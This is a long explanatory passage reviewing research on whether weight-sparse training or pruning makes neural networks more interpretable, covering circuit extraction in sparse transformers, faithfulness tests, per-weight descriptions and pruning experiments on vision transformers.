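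The parts are called nodes. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns a number τᵢ for each node, which determines whether the node stays in the circuit:

activation of node i = xᵢ if τᵢ is above 0, otherwise the average of xᵢ over the training text

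The set of these on-off choices is called a mask. The search changes only the mask, leaving the model's weights alone, and minimises

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. They usually compared circuits at a task loss of 0.15 nats, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Fixing a sparse circuit's nodes at their average values, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient in this test.

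Part of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring size mainly by counting edges. Suppose ten neurons read from ten residual coordinates. A dense network has 100 edges between them, however small some of the weights are, while a sparse network might have only ten. The search deletes nodes, not edges, so it doesn't test whether the dense circuit needs its smallest weights. Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement also had few neurons but many weights.

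### Closing a string with nine weights

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, which determines where it attends, and the second neuron's signal as a value, which determines what it copies. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

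Suppose the product of query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens (these numbers are invented). Attention weights are proportional to e raised to this product. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the opening mark gets 148/(148 + 20), or about 88% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88 for a double mark and −0.88 for a single mark.

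Gao and colleagues also tested this account's simplifying assumption that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training text, so the circuit explains how the model closes strings but not everything those nodes do.

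Other circuits were more complicated. One that tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less so than in dense models.

### A failure that dense models share

Another task is to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The sparse model appears to do this in three steps. One channel of an attention head becomes active at every opening bracket. The head attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so its output is the channel's average over those tokens. A later head compares this average with a threshold.

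A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list of the same length with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of only 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the sparse model. They tested the long lists on the complete model, so that result doesn't depend on pruning. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

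If such predictions generally carried over, researchers could use sparse models to find weaknesses in dense ones without reading the dense weights. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. A dense model that looked back for the matching bracket might also do worse on long lists, because the bracket would be further away. Researchers could test for this by adding opening brackets in a comment before a long nested list, which should help a model that averages but not one that matches brackets.

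Sparse and dense models also predict many of the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some tokens are easy or hard for almost any model.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to make the connection more direct by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one. Before every attention and feed-forward layer, a bridge translates between their residual vectors:

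hᵢˢ ≈ fᵢ(hᵢᵈ) and hᵢᵈ ≈ gᵢ(hᵢˢ)

Here hᵢᵈ and hᵢˢ are the dense and sparse models' vectors before layer i. The encoder fᵢ applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results, and the decoder gᵢ is another linear map.

Training reduces the errors in both translations. It also uses hybrid runs, where one model processes the first few layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes. The sparse model and the bridges learn to make the output of these runs match the dense model's. The hybrid runs matter because a small translation error can have a large effect on later layers. Two models with L layers can be mixed in 2ᴸ ways, but training covers only runs that switch once.

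They tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one:

change in the dense model = s × (desired activation − current activation) × bridge vector

The strength s runs from 0 to 1, and the bridge vector describes how the node's coordinate appears in the dense model. In a four-layer dense model, changing a node for the type of quotation mark made the model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing another node made the model more likely to write a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but this effect was weaker.

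If bridges worked accurately for every layer and every kind of text, researchers could explain what each dense layer does by studying the corresponding sparse layer. They would not have to interpret the dense model's small weights one by one, even if deleting those weights would damage the model.

The two examples are far from establishing this. Gao and colleagues call them preliminary and chose the nodes by hand, and each test shows only that a direction in the dense model carries some relevant information. One could probably find a similar direction without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average activations on single-quoted strings from those on double-quoted ones. Two layers can also compute similar outputs on ordinary text in different ways, and then they may behave differently on unusual text.

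### Comparing sparse and dense circuits

Further training can also make an existing dense model sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did with attention. In GPT-2, circuits for the same tasks before and after this training overlapped by about 40–50%, so the training evidently reorganised the computation instead of just removing unimportant connections. An explanation of the sparse version would therefore need checking before anyone applied it to the original.

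Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared a dense transformer with a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. Both had learned to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. Sheng and Fu grouped the connections in each circuit by layer, type of component and role in simpler tasks, then compared each model's ten highest-scoring groups. On proofs that both models solved, the two lists shared about three groups, hardly more than if the groups had been picked at random, weighted by their scores.

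The top-ranked attention heads had almost no overlap when Sheng and Fu chose randomly among heads with equal scores. The overlap had at first looked much larger, at about eight of the top ten, because many heads were tied and the selection rule always took tied heads in numerical order.

The low overlap between heads is not strong evidence that the dense and sparse models use different algorithms, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Comparing groups of connections avoids this problem, and at other levels of sparsity these groups overlapped more than the random average. In one pair of circuits, the two models followed a similar rough path from input to answer but used different components, so they may share the outline of an algorithm even if the details differ.

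In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead started with a sparse layer and trained a dense one to imitate it. The sparse layer has ordinary dense weights but allows only eight of its 8,192 neurons to be active at a time, which makes the neurons much easier to interpret. The dense imitation has 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many can be active.

About 80% of each original neuron's measured association with the dense layer was concentrated in roughly 20 dense neurons, while 80% of each dense neuron's association came from about 150 original neurons. One dense neuron combined signals related to parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The dense imitation had learned the kind of mixing that the theory of superposition predicts.

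For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues also averaged the original neurons' weights, in proportion to each original neuron's association with it. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. A similarity of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the summed squares, so the average leaves much of each weight vector unexplained. The experiment shows that a dense layer can imitate a sparse one by mixing the sparse layer's neurons, but it can't show that an ordinary dense network has a simple sparse counterpart.

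### Circuits that the full model does not use

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with models trained on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark to end a sentence, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

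The researcher then tested whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they reflected how the full model reached its answers. In one test, the circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of "he" and "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with a typical probability of at least 95%. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes, but there is no reason to expect the full model to contain a circuit for it.

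Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was missing. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. One attention head attended back to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were strongly active on names.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had different genders. A circuit could therefore produce the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning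 runs, 77 met the target on the pruning sentences, but many of their circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

These tests replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, though this would take about 100 nodes even for a simple pronoun task. The exact failure rates may therefore not apply to the original method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that faithfulness scores can depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to remove the parts of a network outside the circuit.

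### Why a mask can find a circuit that was never there

Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a form of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues took image classifiers with random weights and trained only a mask that set some weights to zero. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) improved the method and matched the accuracy of a trained dense network. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applied such masks to translation.

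A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron has 20 random weights between −1 and 1, on inputs that are always equal to each other. The sum of the weights then acts as a single weight. There are about a million ways to choose which of the 20 to keep, and for any desired value between −1 and 1, some choice will nearly always give a sum within 0.001 of it. Choosing which weights to keep therefore has the same effect as training them.

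*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) learned thousands of tasks with one random network by using different masks. The network itself had not been trained on any of them, so the masks must have supplied what it needed for each task.

Gao and colleagues' masks have less freedom, because they keep or remove whole nodes and favour very small circuits. They could still create a circuit, since there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and producing one word after male names and another after female names is an easy task. Results from random networks show that masks can create circuits, but not how often this happens in a trained sparse model.

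Normalisation layers can make a small circuit seem to explain a model's whole answer when it includes only part of the original signal. These layers divide the residual vector by a measure of its size, so removing most of a model's nodes can amplify the signal from the rest. Suppose 30 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole vector has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 3/10 = 0.3. If a circuit keeps only three of these nodes, it has a tenth of the original signal, but if the vector's size also falls to 1, the normalised signal is still 0.3/1 = 0.3.

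In the replication, dividing by the full model's original sizes prevented this amplification and led to much larger circuits. It also helped circuits from the larger model handle two people of the same gender, but circuits from the smaller model did worse. Gao and colleagues' method may also cause amplification by rescaling and shifting the output scores after pruning. They say it's unclear whether this step is justified in general.

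The search may also discard nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel when it deletes them together. One proposed remedy is to test circuits as Bushnaq and colleagues test their subcomponents, by deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes instead of always deleting all of them. Each adversarial subset should be chosen for a whole batch of texts, because choosing one separately for each text could exploit random noise and make even a faithful circuit fail.

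Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful. In a stricter test, they replaced the activations of irrelevant nodes with values from other texts instead of averages, and good results were much harder to get. They argue that using averages is still reasonable, partly because removing the circuit destroys the full model's performance.

The replication's results are evidence against the extraction method, not against sparse training. The 16-fold difference would have to be measured again with a more faithful method, and it could turn out smaller or larger. The failure on long lists is better established because it appeared in the complete model.

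### Explaining individual weights

Researchers can test single weights without searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters on text like the model's training data. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

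To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight is needed only in those places. They also calculated the inverse, which is the recovery from restoring the weight everywhere else. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

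A weight counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The description for "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The tests covered Gao and colleagues' Python model, the sparse and dense story models from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table shows how many nonzero weights passed on text not used to write the descriptions. The last column counts only those with reliable results across ten further samples.

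| Model | Share of weights that are nonzero | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | about 1% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | about 2% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | nearly all | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | nearly all | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones on the less strict test. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifts the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but it did not change the order of the four models tested.

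The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does there. They can still be more detailed than a description of a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model seems simply to detect numbers, but some of its nine nonzero input weights respond to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled evenly from the nonzero weights in feed-forward layers, so the dense samples must include many small weights. But they grouped the results by each weight's effect on the loss, not by its size, so we can't tell whether small weights were harder to interpret than large ones. The sparse models' nonzero weights had also been repeatedly selected for their size. For this question, it would be better to compare those weights with the largest 2% of the dense model's weights, then test the other 98% separately.

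A larger share of the sparse story model's nonzero weights passed reliably, but the dense model has more weights that did. Out of every 10,000 possible weights, the sparse model has about 200 that are nonzero, and about 19 of those passed. In the dense model, nearly all 10,000 are nonzero, and about 150 passed. That leaves about 9,850 weights without a reliable description in the dense model, compared with about 181 in the sparse one. Some of the weights without one may have no clear role. Others may have effects too small to measure reliably, or a role that a short test on nearby words cannot describe.

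## Does pruning a dense network make its computation simpler?

Training a network to be sparse shapes its computation while it learns. Pruning a trained dense network takes much less compute and starts from the computation that researchers want to understand. If the small weights don't matter for what the network does, removing them should leave the same computation in a simpler form, with units that are easier to interpret, parts that are more separate, or smaller circuits.

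Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possibilities. Pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing weights that obscure a simpler function. It might make the network harder to interpret, because the same concepts would have to be compressed into fewer weights. Or it might make no difference until the network starts to lose accuracy.

### Units that match a concept

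Frankle and Bau tested this with network dissection, which uses images with pixel-level labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit (one channel of a convolutional layer), the method marks the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares these marks with the labels for each concept:

overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

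A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is above 0.05. Suppose a unit marks 200 pixels, 400 pixels have the label "dog", and 30 pixels are in both groups. The two groups cover 570 pixels in total, so the overlap is 30/570, or 0.053, and the unit qualifies. This threshold is low, and a polysemantic unit that responds to both dogs and cars could qualify through its overlap with "dog" alone.

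They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, by magnitude in rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time. (The paper says they removed the largest weights, but this must be a slip, since the methods it follows remove the smallest.) After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. They examined the last 2,048 convolutional units. The number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they covered hardly changed until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Both then declined gradually as accuracy fell.

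The totals were stable, but some individual units changed. After Frankle and Bau had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units still passed the test, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. Frankle and Bau had retrained the networks from almost the beginning of training, as in a lottery ticket experiment, so the result shows that a network with a sixth of the weights can learn about as many interpretable units as a dense one, but it shows little about the original network's small weights.

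In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and likewise found no clear effect. They estimated how easily someone could predict which images activate a unit after seeing other images that activate it strongly or weakly. The correlation between this estimate and the share of weights removed was only 0.092.

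That result is hard to interpret because pruned networks with chance accuracy (about 0.1% for 1,000 classes) also scored highly. A unit that responds to red is easy to predict even if the network cannot classify anything. The units in the output layer scored low, although each represents a single class and should be easy to predict. A measure with these problems could easily miss a real change.

### Groups of strongly connected neurons

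Pruning could also make a network simpler by separating it into parts that people can study one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such parts using only the weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight's absolute value as the strength of a connection. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, with as little connection between clusters as it could find. They scored the result as

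n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of the connections leaving cluster i) / (total strength of the connections at cluster i's neurons)

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters. A lower value means the network separates more cleanly. But any network with few connections separates more easily, so Filan and colleagues also compared the real network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

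The simplest networks tested had four fully connected hidden layers and classified handwritten digits. Before pruning, about 84% of the average cluster's connection strength went to other clusters, compared with 85% in the shuffled copies. After further training that gradually removed 90% of the weights, the figures were 74% and 77%. Most of the drop therefore came from having fewer connections, although the gap between real and shuffled networks also grew. It grew more in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

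The effect did not appear in every kind of network. After pruning, small convolutional networks separated less cleanly than their shuffled copies. Larger ones, trained on small colour pictures, separated more cleanly than their shuffled copies only if they were trained with both dropout and pruning. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

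Clusters also may not correspond to parts that a person could understand. In one experiment, networks memorised random labels for images of random noise, and those trained without dropout separated into clusters about as cleanly as networks that had learned to read digits. Networks that failed to learn the random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. So clusters seem to develop as a network learns, even if there is nothing meaningful to learn. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights can also change the n-cut without changing the network's behaviour.

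### More modular weights without smaller circuits

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared the structure of the weights in vision transformers with their computation. These models process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. The main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity, either by magnitude or with Wanda.

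Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more epochs to recover accuracy, keeping the removed weights at zero. Some trained on the correct labels, and others learned to imitate the dense model's outputs, which is called distillation. Further training changes a model even without pruning, so as a control, Zhang also gave the dense model the same training on labels. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. After Wanda pruning and training on labels, the 70%-sparse model reached 80.4% and the 90%-sparse model reached 61.5%.

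To compare computations, Zhang looked for class circuits. A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to one class when the rest of the model's 74,160 nodes are held at their average activations. Zhang found the circuits with learned masks, as Gao and colleagues did, but guarded against problems that had appeared in the replication of their work. The masks had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Zhang also prevented the normalisation layers from amplifying the remaining signals.

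A circuit can also be smaller simply because it imitates its model less well. Zhang therefore compared circuits at equal fidelity, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a model assigns 10% of images to a class, a circuit that always answers "no" agrees with it 90% of the time, but its κ is 0. For each class, Zhang used the lowest κ of any model's circuit as the standard and trimmed the other models' circuits until they only just met it.

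The table shows the results for the dense model and the Wanda models. The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real weights in the feed-forward layers, so a larger gap means more modular weights. Circuit sizes are averages over 100 classes.

| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Difference from dense, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
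| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | – |
| 70% sparse, distilled | 0.55 | 15.6% | +0.57 |
| 70% sparse, trained on labels | 0.54 | 15.8% | +0.75 |
| 90% sparse, distilled | 1.03 | 15.9% | +0.84 |
| 90% sparse, trained on labels | 1.03 | 15.8% | +0.72 |

Pruning to 90% sparsity made the modularity gap almost four times as large, but the circuits grew slightly, by about 420 to 620 nodes. The circuits for different classes did not become more separate either. In the dense model, 2.66% of all nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits. Relative to circuit size, this shared core hardly changed at 70% sparsity and was about 11% larger at 90% sparsity.

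Further training explains only part of the growth. In a separate comparison, the control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original's, and those of the 70%-sparse Wanda model were 0.58 points larger than the control's. Pruning by magnitude, which removes the small weights directly, increased circuit size most, although it should have reduced it if those weights were clutter. At 70% sparsity, it added 2.12 points, compared with 0.82 for Wanda in the same comparison, and only 8 of the 100 classes had smaller circuits than in the dense model.

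The evidence that circuits did not shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grew. Zhang tried several other settings and a second model, DeiT-B, and none showed a clear decrease. But when nodes outside the circuit took their activations from different images instead of using their average activations, the circuits of the distilled 90%-sparse model were no longer clearly larger. When normalisation could amplify signals again, the distilled models' circuits looked smaller than the dense model's, though the difference could have been chance. The search also doesn't find the smallest possible circuits, since a stronger penalty on size produced circuits in the dense model that were 7.3 points smaller at the same fidelity, about ten times the effect of pruning. Pruned circuits were still somewhat larger under that penalty. Zhang's confidence intervals cover variation between classes but not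 between training runs, so another run might give somewhat different results.

A weakness of the modularity result is that a third of the nodes in Zhang's feed-forward graphs are coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating those coordinates could change the modularity gap without changing what the model computes. The circuit result depends less on these coordinates, since the pruned circuits were still 0.45 to 1.52 points larger when Zhang counted only attention heads and feed-forward neurons.

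### Why counting weights is misleading

The pruned circuits look far simpler when we count weights instead of nodes, but removing weights would produce about the same drop whether or not the computation had changed. The pruned circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights than the dense circuits at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%. Removing 70% of a model's weights already leaves about 3.3 times fewer in a typical part of it, and removing 90% leaves 10 times fewer.

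Zhang's figures show that almost all of the reduction in circuit size came from the whole model getting smaller. The circuits held 22.8% of the weights in the dense model. In the Wanda models trained on labels, they held a slightly larger share of the surviving weights, 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90%. For every 100 weights in the dense model, a circuit therefore held about 22.8 before pruning, 7.3 at 70% sparsity and 2.5 at 90%.

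Counting nodes is biased in the other direction. Pruning individual weights rarely removes all of a node's connections, so a node can lose most of its inputs and still count as one node. Pruning does leave fewer inputs to trace, but still too many to trace them all, because keeping 2.5% of the roughly 85 million weights in DeiT-III's linear layers leaves about 2 million.

Pruning and sparse training may differ because pruning deletes parts of a computation that the network learned with all its weights available. A network that is sparse while it trains can learn a different computation that needs fewer connections. Zhang suggests this may be why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in their sparse language models. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test the idea.

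### Putting the removed weights back

Zhang also tested whether the removed weights had affected the dense model's output. The test used DeiT-III at 70% sparsity without further training, so removing weights was the only cause of the damage. For each of the 100 classes, Zhang restored some of the removed weights to their original values and measured how much of that class's lost log-probability this recovered.

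The weights came from inside the class's dense circuit, meaning that each connected two nodes in that circuit. Restoring them reversed 93% of the total damage from Wanda pruning and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. On average, Zhang restored 3.6% of the weights in the linear layers after Wanda pruning and 4.1% after magnitude pruning, or roughly one in twenty of those removed. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, reversed at most 42% of the damage.

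The American alligator class had the largest drop in log-probability after Wanda pruning. Accuracy on this class fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the class's own circuit. Restoring those weights recovered 79% of the lost log-probability, compared with 28% for weights from other classes' circuits.

The restored weights might have helped only because they had higher pruning scores than the rest. To rule this out, Zhang restored equal numbers of weights inside and outside the circuit, from the same layers and ranges of pruning score.

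| Restored weights | Damage reversed, Wanda | Damage reversed, magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the class's own circuit | 94% | 81% |
| Outside it, matched for layer and score | 8% | 6% |

In all 100 classes and for both pruning methods, the weights inside the circuit reversed more of the damage than the matched weights outside it. In DeiT-B, they reversed 79% of the damage from Wanda and 69% of the damage from magnitude pruning, compared with 13% and 8% for the matched weights.

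The Wanda column alone would not show that small weights matter, because a large weight can have a low Wanda score if its input is weak. Magnitude pruning scores weights only by size, so all the restored weights in the magnitude column are among the model's smallest 70%. The control compares them with similarly small weights in the same layers. The restored weights' effect depended heavily on which nodes they connected, which cannot be determined from their size.

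The contrast of 81% with 6% overstates how well circuits locate useful weights, because every weight in the control has at least one end at a node that the class hardly needs. A harder test compares circuits with scores that rank weights by their importance for the class without using a circuit. The best of five such scores reversed 65% of the damage from Wanda and 66% from magnitude pruning, while a new sample from the circuits reversed 95% and 82%. The circuits therefore add information that these scores lack, but much of the benefit is available without circuits.

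When a class's circuit was restored, the share of other classes' images that the model assigned to that class rose by only 0.1 percentage points, so the model wasn't simply choosing the class more often. Its accuracy on those images also improved, by 4.1 points after Wanda pruning and 8.7 after magnitude pruning, so the restored weights were not specific to one class.

The experiment is strong evidence that many small weights affected what the dense model did, but it doesn't show that any one of them has a role a person could describe. Zhang restored about three million weights at a time, and they may have helped mainly by returning the circuit's nodes to their usual range of values. The experiment also doesn't show that a model needs these weights to do well. After two more epochs of training, the magnitude-pruned model reached 80.3% accuracy with 70% of its weights still at zero.

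Classes with larger dense circuits also tended to lose more accuracy after pruning to 90% and training on labels, with rank correlations of 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for magnitude pruning. But when Zhang predicted the losses of held-out classes, adding circuit size to other known factors clearly improved the predictions only for magnitude pruning. Differences in circuit size could help explain the uneven damage that Hooker and colleagues found, though a correlation does not establish the cause.

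### Measures that change for other reasons

Comparing a pruned model only with the original can confuse the effects of pruning with those of further training. Zhang measured how well important neurons near the output distinguished one class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In DeiT-III, the score was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 in the 70%-sparse Wanda model trained on labels, and 0.773 in the control, which was trained further without pruning. The pruned model's neurons were therefore less selective than the original's but slightly more selective than the control's. In DeiT-B, they were less selective than the control's.

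Zhang also applied this test to sparse autoencoder features, which scored 0.687 in the original model, 0.673 in the control and 0.661 in the 70%-sparse model. The features had not become more selective, but part of the decline may be because the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned model's activations less accurately.

Attribution maps highlight the pixels that seem to matter most for a prediction. A common test deletes pixels in the map's order and records how fast the model loses confidence, since a faster loss should mean a better map. The maps for pruned models scored better on this test, but pruned models also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over random order fell from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%.

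Holding a random 10% of nodes at their averages hurt the sparse models more than the dense model. The dense model kept 76% of its accuracy and the control kept 74%, while the 70%-sparse models kept about half and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none. The removed weights may therefore have made the dense model more robust, for example by providing backup routes that the model doesn't need on ordinary accuracy tests.

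Other work also found that pruning could make attribution maps worse. According to *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), Ghosh and Batmanghelich showed that the highlighted pixels moved from objects to the background as sparsity increased. The same paper mentions "sweet spots" where both accuracy and perceived explainability improve. Researchers would need to apply Zhang's controls before attributing such improvements to the removal of weights.

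Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) make a more drastic claim in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, that interpretability collapses under extreme sparsity. But they limited activations, not weights. They attached sparse autoencoders to a small image model and reduced the number of autoencoder units that could be active at once from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the units almost never became active on one set of synthetic images, and 63% on another. This is not surprising, since so few units were allowed to be active for any image.

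The numbers are also inconsistent. For the simpler set of images, one table gives 1,188 specialised units at the final setting, while another gives 328 and lists 1,188 as the starting value. The number of specialised units on the more complex images rose by 82% after 100 more epochs of training, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent collapse. The study is therefore poor evidence about pruning in general, and it does not bear directly on small weights.

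### Features in pruned language models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared dense and pruned language models by training sparse autoencoders on both and matching their features. Rare features survived pruning far better than frequent ones. This doesn't contradict the evidence that pruning and similar edits damage rarely used facts first, because representing something is different from recalling facts about it. For example, a rare feature could still represent a company's name after the model has lost the connections it needs to recall who runs the company.

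According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), this work also found that Wanda preserved the features better than magnitude pruning did, which fits its smaller effect on perplexity. But a feature's survival did not necessarily predict how much the model's output depended on it. Matching features can show how much of the dense model's representation remains, but a pruned model could keep every feature and still connect them in as complicated a way as the dense model does.
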